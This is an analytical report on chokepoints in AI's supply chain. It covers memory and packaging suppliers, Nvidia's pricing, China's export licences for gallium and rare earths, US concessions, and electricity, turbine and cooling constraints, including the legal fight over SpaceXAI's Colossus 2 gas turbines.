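Samsung's chip division made about $80 billion in operating profit between July and September 2026, based on figures in *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026). That is slightly more than the $77.5 billion Nvidia reported for its quarter to late October. SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit. The growth rates in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) imply that its revenue was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier while its costs were only 1.6 times as high, so most of the revenue growth must have come from higher prices.

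Rising prices also pushed Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to 87% (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). TSMC's was 66.4% (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, little changed from 73.4% a year earlier, although revenue doubled over that period. Buyers want more of its chips than it can deliver, so Nvidia has probably charged less than the shortage would allow, which leaves it some room to choose which buyers to supply.

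Memory is now cutting into that margin. In late 2025 it made up 63% of the four largest designers' spending on accelerator components, up from 52% in early 2024 (Somala, 2026, *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*). If that share held for Nvidia and components were its only production cost, memory would cost it about 16 cents per dollar of sales. A doubling of memory prices would then cut its gross margin from 75% to 59% unless it raised its own prices. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*). Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing for the following year.

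The cloud companies ultimately pay the higher component prices. Somala notes that these accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft planned to invest in its 2026 financial year, and led Meta to raise its budget by $10 billion. But nothing suggests that the suppliers asked either company for anything besides payment.

### Contracts, deposits and favoured customers

Memory makers used to sell into a cycle of booms and gluts. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, describes the business as shifting to long-term contracts, at least for now. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices move within an agreed band, and customers put down deposits. Counting deals still under negotiation, the company considers its memory effectively sold out through 2029. 董 reports that customers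 want more than twice what it can supply.

Micron has signed 26 agreements under which customers must pay whether or not they take the memory. The agreements are worth about $150 billion in future revenue, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Samsung has sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2027.

SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, while Samsung cites market researchers who expect it to continue in 2028. Both companies benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because worried buyers sign early and pay deposits. But the deposits are good evidence that buyers expect supply to be short for several years.

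This system favours buyers with cash. Amazon or Microsoft can pay for memory years in advance, but a new AI developer usually can't, so it has to rent computing from a company that did. The shortage can therefore determine who builds large models, even if no supplier intends it to.

The contracts also limit the suppliers. SK Hynix can't stop deliveries under a five-year agreement over objections to what a customer is training, unless the terms allow it. It has more freedom with the capacity outside these agreements, which it intends to use flexibly as the market changes (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*).

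Ordinary computer buyers have clearly lost out. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, the unit serving them was also Micron's only one to ship less memory that quarter.

It is much harder to show that a supplier's choice changed which AI developer could build. The nearest case is at TSMC. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple still take most of its advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip-design arm, Annapurna, has gained a larger share. More chips for Amazon means more computing power for Anthropic, which trains its models on Amazon's systems. However, Chen's unnamed sources link the change to Amazon's growing number of chip designs, so TSMC seems to have followed its customer's orders, as any manufacturer would.

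Nvidia's choices about early deliveries could matter more. Its first Rubin systems went to Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and to CoreWeave and Nebius, two much smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. A developer that gets a new generation months before its rivals gains a real advantage. But the list of recipients doesn't show whether Nvidia favoured these companies or filled orders in the sequence they arrived. Establishing that would require records of who asked for systems, when, and what Nvidia offered them, which suppliers don't publish.

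### Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and other ways out

At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges about four dollars for something that costs it one dollar to make. This gives its largest customers a strong reason to design their own chips, as Google has done with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs. A refusal by Nvidia to supply it would probably hurt Google less than any other leading AI developer.

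These chips do little to reduce the other suppliers' power. Like an Nvidia accelerator, a TPU needs high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's packaging. If Google replaced every Nvidia chip it owns with a TPU, it would still depend on the same three memory makers.

Developers without chips can buy or rent them from those that have them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) mentions that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by the rival developer SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest sites.

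This reduces Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia but gives its competitors power over it. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its control of a bottleneck input to shut out rivals, and Akimitsu regards this as the main way a concentrated supplier exercises power over firms downstream. Unlike a memory maker such as SK Hynix, Google and SpaceXAI would benefit if Anthropic fell behind, so they have a motive to refuse to supply it. For now they seem to prefer the revenue. Nvidia may acquire a similar motive, since it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

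Buyers have also found second sources. Nvidia used to get nearly all its high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, but in June 2026 it approved all three makers for the newest generation. Early estimates cited by techsoda still put SK Hynix's share of the orders for Rubin at 60% to 70%. By October, the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in total sales of high-bandwidth memory. A supplier can lose its lead within months even if no new firm enters the market.

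Intel offers a packaging method called EMIB, which connects the dies with small silicon bridges instead of placing them all on one large layer. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the cost and limited capacity of TSMC's method have created an opening for alternatives. TSMC has about 25 construction projects under way. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Taiwan should follow in early 2028.

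### Refusing a customer that can go elsewhere

When a supplier refuses to sell to a company, the damage depends on how much its rivals can make, even if they are all sold out. Suppose SK Hynix makes 60 units of memory, its two rivals make 40 between them, and two AI companies buy 50 units each. If SK Hynix refuses the first company and sells everything to the second, the second no longer needs the rivals' memory, so the first can buy all 40 of their units and loses a fifth of its supply. A small developer that needs only 10 units might lose nothing. Long contracts and the work of adapting a chip to another maker's memory both slow this reshuffling.

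If TSMC, which has a 90% share of advanced packaging, made the same refusal, the first company would be left with 10 units instead of 50. TSMC could therefore do far more harm than any memory maker, and in a shortage the refusal would cost it little that year.

Cutting off a large customer would hurt TSMC later. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If TSMC cut off one of them over a single demand, it would lose a large customer, and that company would have the money and the motive to pay for Intel's or Samsung's expansion. The other four would worry about being cut off too.

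Nvidia has been reducing its dependence on such customers. The largest cloud companies provided 56% of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, down from about 69% a year earlier, judging by the growth rates it reported. Smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses made up most of the difference, and each would find it harder than Google to replace Nvidia.

TSMC comes closest to using its position for something other than money. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources heard TSMC assert its bargaining power increasingly explicitly in its October earnings call. On that call, TSMC's C.C. Wei discussed Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops AI. TSMC might use the plant's capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate it. This could turn a possible competitor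 into another TSMC site, although a manufacturer also has ordinary reasons to want control over quality. The two sides were still negotiating, and the demand concerned who makes chips, not how anyone develops AI.

South Korea's government could make a stronger threat than either of its memory makers. A ban on exports by both SK Hynix and Samsung would remove about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory from the market, and buyers could not switch from one to the other. But it would also put at risk two companies that together made more than $140 billion in operating profit in a single quarter, so the threat would be hard to believe in an ordinary dispute. Nvidia has tried hard to keep the Chinese market, but its latest forecast assumes no sales of data-centre chips there because of decisions by the American and Chinese governments.

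| Link | Memory makers | TSMC | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Held, though shorter stacks save some memory | Held | Weaker for Google and Amazon |
| Slow supply | Held, by their own forecasts until 2028 or 2030 | Held, with new plants due in 2027 and 2028 | Held, because it relies on the other two |
| Few holders | Three firms | Nearly one | One leader with growing rivals |
| Refusal | Contracts cover much of the output | Possible, but its largest customers would pay for rivals | Possible, especially through early deliveries |
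| Unequal harm | Weak, since rivals can step in | Strong in the short run | Strong against small customers |
| Concession | Higher prices and deposits | Seeks to run a possible rival's plant | Mostly money |
| Lasting power | Some contracts run to 2031 | As long as its technical lead lasts | Eroding where customers design chips |

An expert could fairly call memory a "binding" constraint in late 2026, when customers are redesigning accelerators to use less of it. In late 2024 the same label would have fit packaging. But the supplier of the scarcest part is not necessarily the most powerful one. Extra memory would now allow more additional accelerators to be built than extra packaging would, yet a refusal to supply by TSMC would hurt a developer more than one by SK Hynix.

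## Refined minerals: China's export licences

In 2025 China cut exports of several metals that other countries could not quickly get elsewhere, and the United States then relaxed some of its restrictions. This is the clearest case in AI's supply chain of a threat to withhold an upstream input being followed by concessions. Some of the concessions involved chips, but none of those made public gave China a say in how American companies develop AI.

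### What the metals do

An accelerator's logic die is silicon, so AI depends on these metals mainly through the equipment around it. Manufacturers use gallium arsenide wafers to make chips for phones and Wi-Fi, and gallium nitride wafers to make chips that handle electric power efficiently, including in data centres. Gallium arsenide accounts for 92% of the gallium used in wafers, according to *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer, 2026), a paper from the EU Institute for Security Studies. Gallium nitride makers need so little gallium that recycled metal could meet part of their demand, so a shortage would probably hurt phone makers before data centres.

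Germanium keeps signals from fading in fibre-optic cables, which also connect the racks of servers inside a data centre.

The rare earths are 17 closely related metals, some of which make very strong permanent magnets. The most common of these magnets, made of neodymium, iron and boron, weakens when hot, so manufacturers add dysprosium and terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths. Hard drives and many wind turbines contain rare-earth magnets. ASML's lithography machines do too, so China could in principle obstruct the production of machines that it isn't allowed to buy.

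### Widespread ore and concentrated refineries

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, including nearly all the heavy ones, and makes 94% of the magnets made from them. It also produces almost all new gallium, and it produced 74% of the world's germanium in 2024. As recently as 1990, Western countries refined almost 90% of the world's gallium and over half of its germanium.

Geology explains little of the change. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's rare-earth reserves but mines almost none of them. Official statistics list no gallium reserves because, Akimitsu explains, the metal has no deposits of its own. It occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ore, which contains more than a million tonnes of gallium worldwide, compared with world gallium production of 909 tonnes in 2025.

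The reserve figures understate how much ore other countries could use, because they count only what miners can profitably extract at current prices. A shortage that raises the price therefore enlarges the reserve. But a mine can take a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, and once a new refinery opens, Chinese producers can cut their prices until it fails.

Cheaper Chinese supply has repeatedly helped drive producers elsewhere out of the market. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, the American company Molycorp tried to revive its mine in California. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, partly because Chinese overproduction had driven prices down.

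Chinese producers could sell at low prices because the state supported them. Teer cites an estimate of $9 billion to $10 billion in support for rare earths between 2010 and 2019. The government also set high production quotas, provided cheap electricity and tolerated pollution that would have closed plants elsewhere. Between 2005 and 2020 China stored about 948 tonnes of gallium, more than the world now produces in a year, and it could flood the market with such a stock. Since 2008 China has also banned exports of some technology for refining rare earths.

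The claim that ore is widespread is weaker for the heavy rare earths, because reserve figures usually combine all 17 metals. China mines 84% of the world's dysprosium and neighbouring Myanmar another 9%, so new dysprosium refineries elsewhere would need new mines as well.

### From licences to a ban

China introduced its controls in steps, most of them soon after an American restriction or tariff.

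| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan join controls on chipmaking tools | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Wider chip controls | Licences for graphite |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| February 2025 | Extra 10% tariff | Licences for tungsten and four other metals |
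| April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them |
| October 2025 | Affiliates Rule, covering firms owned by blacklisted companies | Five more rare earths, and products made abroad |

The Ministry of Commerce can approve an export licence application quickly, refuse it or leave it pending, so the government can change the supply without changing the law. Apart from the 2024 ban, the controls apply to buyers in every country. One likely reason is that the United States buys many of these metals inside Japanese and European components, so a restriction on American buyers alone would have been easy to get around.

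The October 2025 controls went much further. They required a licence for some foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if a Chinese machine had helped make them. A magnet made in Japan from Australian ore could have needed Beijing's permission. The controls copied the American foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict exports of chips made in Taiwan. The ministry would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced chips or for developing AI with possible military uses. In *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, Baskaran (2025) judged that the controls strengthened China's position before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

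### Fewer shipments and higher prices

The first controls were easy to underestimate because they often did not reduce supply at once. But the licence requirements of April 2025 caused serious disruption. In one survey, European companies reported 141 licence applications, of which the ministry had approved only 19 by early September. The survey also found seven production stoppages in August, with another 46 expected in September. Some manufacturers, including European and American carmakers, had to use up their stocks or halt production.

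Shipments partly recovered late in the year, but by Teer's figures, average exports of 12 of the 15 products he tracks were still below their earlier level, some by more than 70%. Chinese export figures for gallium and germanium don't match European import figures, so the exact size of the falls is uncertain.

Over 2025, dysprosium and terbium cost four times as much in Europe as in China. This helped Chinese manufacturers compete, but refiners without an export licence had to sell at the lower domestic price.

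A few dozen European companies have Chinese suppliers with "general licences", which don't require approval for each shipment. Even these licences cap a buyer's annual imports at its average over the previous three years. A firm whose imports had grown from 1 tonne to 2 and then 4 would need 8 tonnes the next year at the same rate, but could get only 2.3. The cap does little harm to a stable industry but could severely restrict one growing as fast as AI hardware.

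Applicants also have to disclose a lot about their business, sometimes including production data, photographs of components and the names of customers. China can use this information to see which foreign manufacturers depend most on its exports. Some European firms feared that the forms would also reveal how their products work. The United States also collects information under its chip controls, but mostly to establish who will use a chip.

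None of the stoppages Teer describes involved an accelerator maker. The controls caused enough damage to pressure governments, but there is little sign that they slowed AI development.

### What Washington gave up

The best-documented exchange followed Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year and soon did the same with its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut a tariff on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. Both governments presented these steps as part of one deal.

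An earlier exchange had directly involved chips. In July 2025, Washington again allowed American chip-design software to be sold to China. But it had banned those sales only weeks before, as a counter-threat, and it kept its older controls on advanced chips.

The evidence is less clear for Nvidia's H20, the AI chip that the US government allowed back into China that summer, but the minerals were probably one reason among several. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters in July that the decision was part of the agreement on magnets, which is strong evidence of a link. But Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales, and the government took a share of the revenue. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how security experts and former officials condemned the reversal, while other critics of China assumed that such a friendly step must be meant to win something from Beijing.

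Only the timing suggests that Trump approved exports of the more powerful H200 to China in December 2025 in return for minerals. China then kept about 600,000 of these chips waiting in Hong Kong, which would be odd if it had wanted them in exchange for its minerals.

Teer makes the broader claim that rare earths were part of the reason the Trump administration abandoned a roughly eight-year-old US policy of trying to stay as far ahead of China as possible in basic technologies. He also thinks China's controls prevented a large expansion of the limits on ASML's exports. Both claims are plausible, and American officials' fear of a "blow up" with China over smuggled chips supports them. But nobody can observe what restrictions Washington would otherwise have imposed.

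The halt to new restrictions ended in November 2026, when the Commerce Department extended its controls to rented computing power and tightened its checks on foreign chip factories. China had not ended the truce by the start of December.

China had less visible success elsewhere. It pressed the European Union to remove its tariffs on Chinese electric cars and the Netherlands to allow sales of more advanced ASML machines. Neither demand appears to have been fully met. In early 2026 China stopped exports of certain minerals to Japan to punish it for Prime Minister Takaichi's statement that Japan might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. The halt may have been meant partly as a warning to other governments.

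### Two months at a time

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and the White House then published a fact sheet that covered mineral supplies. They met again at the White House in September, but neither meeting ended the licensing system. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the October controls was due to expire, China extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the extension preserved part of the deal between the two presidents. The governments were still negotiating a broader trade agreement, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

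Two weeks later China extended the suspension of its 2024 ban to 27 January. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times confirms in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that sales to the American military remain forbidden. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the licence requirements of April 2025 also remain in force for all seven rare earths. The truce therefore covers only the newest and broadest controls, and a manufacturer that needs dysprosium still has to apply for a licence.

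A two-month extension maintains the threat during negotiations, although the talks may simply have taken longer than expected. The extension also gives every buyer a reason to look for another supplier.

### Alumina plants, new refineries and stockpiles

Gallium should be the easiest of these metals to source outside China. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product in making aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Recovering it would require extra equipment but no new mine or refinery. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. If Western plants supplied a third of that, they would produce more than the whole world does now.

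The projects under way are much smaller. The table gives their plans as of April 2026.

| Project | Product | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, Western Australia | Gallium | 100 tonnes a year, starting in 2026 |
| Metlen, Greece | Gallium | 50 tonnes a year, starting in 2027 and complete in 2028 |
| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | Gallium, germanium and antimony | Production to start between 2027 and 2029 |
| Lynas, Malaysia | Heavy rare earths | Already refines dysprosium and terbium; four more by mid-2027 |
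| MP Materials, United States | Heavy rare earths | Large-scale refining by mid-2026 |
| Caremag, France | Dysprosium and terbium | 15% of world production, with no date given |

The two gallium projects with stated volumes would together produce the equivalent of about 16% of world output in 2025. They would cover a larger share of demand outside China, because China uses some of its own gallium.

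Rare earths will take longer. The International Energy Agency, whose projections Teer cites, expects existing and planned projects to meet half of the demand outside China for mined rare earths by 2035, but only a quarter of the demand for refined ones and a fifth for magnets. The process can be slow. Japan began supporting the Australian company Lynas in 2011, after China's restrictions the year before, and by 2025 Lynas mined just over 7% of the world's rare earths.

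The main new policy is a guaranteed price, which protects a refinery from being undercut. Japanese buyers have committed to buying 5,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year from Lynas until 2038, for at least $110 a kilogram. If China pushed the market price down to $60, they would pay $250 million a year more than the market price. The American government has given MP Materials a similar guarantee for ten years and agreed to buy a stake of about 15% in the company. These are small sums for governments, so the slow progress is hard to explain by cost alone. Building the plants and training people to run them also takes years.

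Buyers can also use less. The US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would cut the use of heavy rare earths in certain magnets by 43%. If a second doubling had the same effect, quadrupling the price would cut their use by about two-thirds (1 − 0.57²). But redesigning a magnet takes time, and ordinary ferrite magnets are only about a tenth as strong as neodymium ones.

The size of the existing alternative is also uncertain. The International Energy Agency puts Japan's share of magnet production at about 4%, but other sources put it at about 15%. With an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing Chinese magnets would multiply a buyer's costs by about 4.1 if China has 94% of the market, but by 2.6 if it has 85%.

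Stockpiles could cover the wait for new plants, and money is hardly an obstacle. At an assumed price of $2,000 a kilogram, a year of world gallium production would cost $1.8 billion, less than the AI industry invests in a day. But the metal is hard to buy, because China refuses licences to traders it suspects of stockpiling, and the limits on general licences leave little to put aside. A reserve would have been easier to build before 2023. The United States is now building one, and the European Union has sought an agreement with Washington on critical minerals, Bermingham reports in *From China's chokehold to Trump's stockpile*. In a crisis, though, American and Japanese stocks would probably go to American and Japanese companies first.

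China has its own reasons to limit the damage, since a complete cut-off would make new refineries elsewhere look worthwhile and could provoke restrictions on the chipmaking technology that China still imports. These risks may be why it let shipments recover in late 2025. Smuggling also weakens China's control, and in May 2025 several ministries began a campaign against exporters who send minerals through third countries.

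### A cheap threat against a larger economy

The concessions need not contradict Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulation, which ranks the United States above China, because it models the threat of ending all trade. Carrying out that threat would cost China its sales of phones, machinery and clothes to America, while withholding a few metals costs it only the sales of those metals.

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries. One has an economy worth 70 units of labour and supplies a single input to the other, whose economy is worth 50. If the supplier withholds some of the input, it loses one unit, or 1.4% of its economy, while its customer loses five, or 10%. The customer can't reverse this imbalance by refusing to buy, because that would cause the same losses to each country.

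A supplier can therefore have a strong threat against a country that would win a wider trade war. The simulation also understates the mineral threat, as it does the threat from ASML's machines. The simulation's ranking may still matter if a dispute escalates. Washington could answer a mineral ban by threatening much more of China's trade, but carrying out that threat would be expensive for Americans too. Narrow U.S. threats, such as the ban on design software, were easier to trade for minerals.

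The cost of a complete mineral cut-off is much less certain. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the October controls, if fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including $1.5 trillion in the United States. The US Geological Survey (USGS) model estimates that a year without Chinese samarium would cost the United States $4.5 billion, its highest figure for any Chinese mineral. The IEA figure covers many rare earths at once and counts all the production that depends on them. That production would all stop only if firms found no substitutes or stocks. The USGS model treats one mineral at a time and allows for adjustment. A cut-off of all the rare earths would probably cost an amount between the two estimates.

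### Leverage over trade, and a little over chips

| Link | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Held for manufacturing, less direct for AI | Carmakers stopped production; accelerators are mostly silicon |
| Slow supply | Held for heavy rare earths, weaker for gallium | New refining will meet a quarter of outside demand by 2035 |
| Few holders | Held | One government licenses nearly all heavy rare earths and gallium |
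| Refusal | Held, with some smuggling | Only 19 of 141 applications approved in the survey |
| Unequal harm | Held in the short run | The metals are cheap for China to withhold, but new refineries would take its customers |
| Concession | Held for trade and some chip technology | The Busan deal and the return of design software |
| Lasting power | Partial | Two-month extensions, and new American chip controls in November 2026 |

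China came closer to completing the chain than the United States did with its chip controls, mainly because it offered the other side a way to regain supplies. In return, it obtained relief from American pressure. If that relief included access to the H20 chip, it increased the computing power available to Chinese developers without restricting what American developers could build.

A rating of scarcity alone would have missed China's leverage, because gallium was plentiful before 2023 and experts would have been right to rate its scarcity as "none".

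## Electricity and water: many local gatekeepers

A data centre needs permission from several local bodies before it can get electricity or water, and each can hold a project up for years. Their objections have delayed data centres, moved them and changed how companies power and cool them. But no government or company controls AI's electricity or water the way China controls gallium, and there is little sign that any utility, regulator or town has gained a say in what an AI developer builds.

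### Getting electricity to a data centre

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity over long distances from power plants to substations near the customers, which lower the voltage. The grid stores very little, so supply has to match demand at every moment. When a company asks to connect a large data centre, the local utility and the regional grid operator study whether the existing plants and lines could serve it on the hottest or coldest day of the year. If not, someone has to build more capacity first. Later requests wait behind earlier ones in what the industry calls the connection queue.

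The five-year wait for new American power plants also affects data centres, which wait in a separate queue, because a region short of power can't safely promise more until new plants connect. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, puts the wait for a data centre at over five years in Virginia and elsewhere on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States.

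Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The 2025 total was only 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, as given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) attributes less than a tenth of this decade's growth in world demand to AI.

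The shortages are local. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity. They use 4% to 5% of America's, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* cites a forecast that this share will reach 9% to 17% by 2030. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Developers often apply in several places and keep the best offer, so they will never build many of these centres, but every application lengthens the queue.

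The delays already affect forecasts. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and the projection for 2030 implies about 14% a year from now on. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that its outlook has hardly changed in a year, despite the AI boom, because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains limit how much companies can build in the near term.

### Who can say no

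| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse or delay | How a developer gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility or grid operator | A connection, or enough capacity | Generates its own power or uses another grid |
| Utility regulator | New plants and lines, and the rates that pay for them | Goes to another state |
| Environmental regulator | Permits for air pollution and water use | Changes the design, claims an exemption or moves |
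| Town or county | Permission to use the land | Builds in the next town |
| Turbine maker | An early delivery date | Rents, buys used machines or uses smaller ones |

Turbine makers are the most concentrated of these groups. GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026) reports 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract, 63 of them reserved factory slots and the rest firm orders. The company shipped 3 gigawatts that quarter. Even at its target of 20 gigawatts a year, it would need almost six years to fill the contracts, and Jaffe (2026) reports that it is now offering delivery in 2031. He puts Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines at 35.

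If those three companies were the whole market and their backlogs measured their shares, the HHI would be about 4,000, close to the score for high-bandwidth memory. The comparison is rough because the three count their orders differently and smaller manufacturers also sell turbines.

Turbine makers, like memory makers, have raised prices and expanded cautiously. In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive saw no reason yet to plan to produce more than 20 gigawatts a year, and agreed that an analyst's figure of $2,500 per kilowatt for American orders fairly reflected the market (Utility Dive).

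AI developers can afford that price. A site with 1 megawatt of computing equipment may need 1.4 megawatts of generation once cooling and other losses are included, which would cost $3.5 million at $2,500 per kilowatt. The whole site, chips included, costs about $38 million per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. Doubling the price of turbines would therefore raise the cost of the site by about 9%. As with gallium, being unable to get turbines at all is a more serious threat than a higher price.

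### Colossus 2 and the turbines across the state line

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), shows how much a developer can build without a grid connection. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that by June 2026 the site had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. It had been the largest AI data centre in operation, but by November the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

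In mid-May 2026 Colossus 2 had no utility power. xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, parked gas turbines on trailers there, and run power lines to the data centre. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* links the choice of Mississippi to opposition in Memphis, where the company had already used turbines to start its first site.

The number of turbines kept growing. In August 2025 a consultant for the company told Mississippi's environmental regulator that the company planned to have 16. Court exhibits cited by the Democratic congressman Pallone (2026) in a letter to Elon Musk show 27 in early January 2026 and 57 in May. By July the regulator had counted 69, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

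SpaceX, which now owns the company, disclosed some of its power costs when it went public. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines* reports an agreement to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, and orders for another $925 million through 2029. SpaceX also rents turbines and pays for gas. The turbine purchases are small compared with the capital cost of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at $35.8 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power at the two Colossus sites, which would cover both turbine purchases in less than two and a half months.

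The company ran the trailer-mounted turbines without air permits. Mississippi's regulator had told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile and each would stay for less than a year. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in a new rule that it regulates combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens' groups enforce it themselves. The NAACP alleges that 27 turbines could release some 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. It also wants the court to stop xAI from running turbines without permits, according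 to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP.

Fines alone would probably not change the company's plans. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $3.4 million a day, or 8% of what Anthropic pays. A shutdown would be far more serious. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order in May, the company answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

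The federal government sided with the company. In June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that the company's model, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models fit for national-security work. The judge refused to dismiss the case on 19 October. Within days the department filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the suit (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

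On 30 October the judge ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and let the case go ahead. The state has been more helpful to the company. In March it approved a separate set of 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld that decision after a hearing in November.

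This case could affect who develops AI, though none of the plaintiffs asked for that. Anthropic isn't a party to the lawsuit, but it trains and runs models on computing power that depends on the Southaven turbines. If the court shut the turbines down, Anthropic would lose some of that computing power because of a dispute about smog. The judge can only enforce the Clean Air Act, so she can't offer to leave the turbines running in exchange for safety tests on Grok.

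### Cooling with water or with electricity

Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles through moving air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporating a litre takes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes

1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.5 litres

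When water evaporates in a cooling tower, its salts stay behind, so operators have to drain some of the remaining water before the salts build up too much. If they let the salts reach four times their original concentration, they drain one litre for every three that evaporate. The tower then needs about 2 litres of fresh water per kilowatt-hour.

A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If evaporation removed all the heat, the site would consume about 1.3 billion litres of water a year, or 3.6 million a day, roughly as much as 3,000 American homes use. Including the water it drains, it would have to take in about 1.75 billion litres a year. Many sites use much less because they can cool with outside air for part of the year.

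Dry cooling blows air over sealed pipes, as a car radiator does, and evaporates no water. Its fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling, particularly in hot weather. If cooling and other losses add 20% to the computers' power use with evaporative cooling and 30% with dry cooling, a site limited to a 100-megawatt connection can run 83 megawatts of computers with evaporative cooling but only 77 with dry cooling. Saving water would then mean running about 8% fewer chips.

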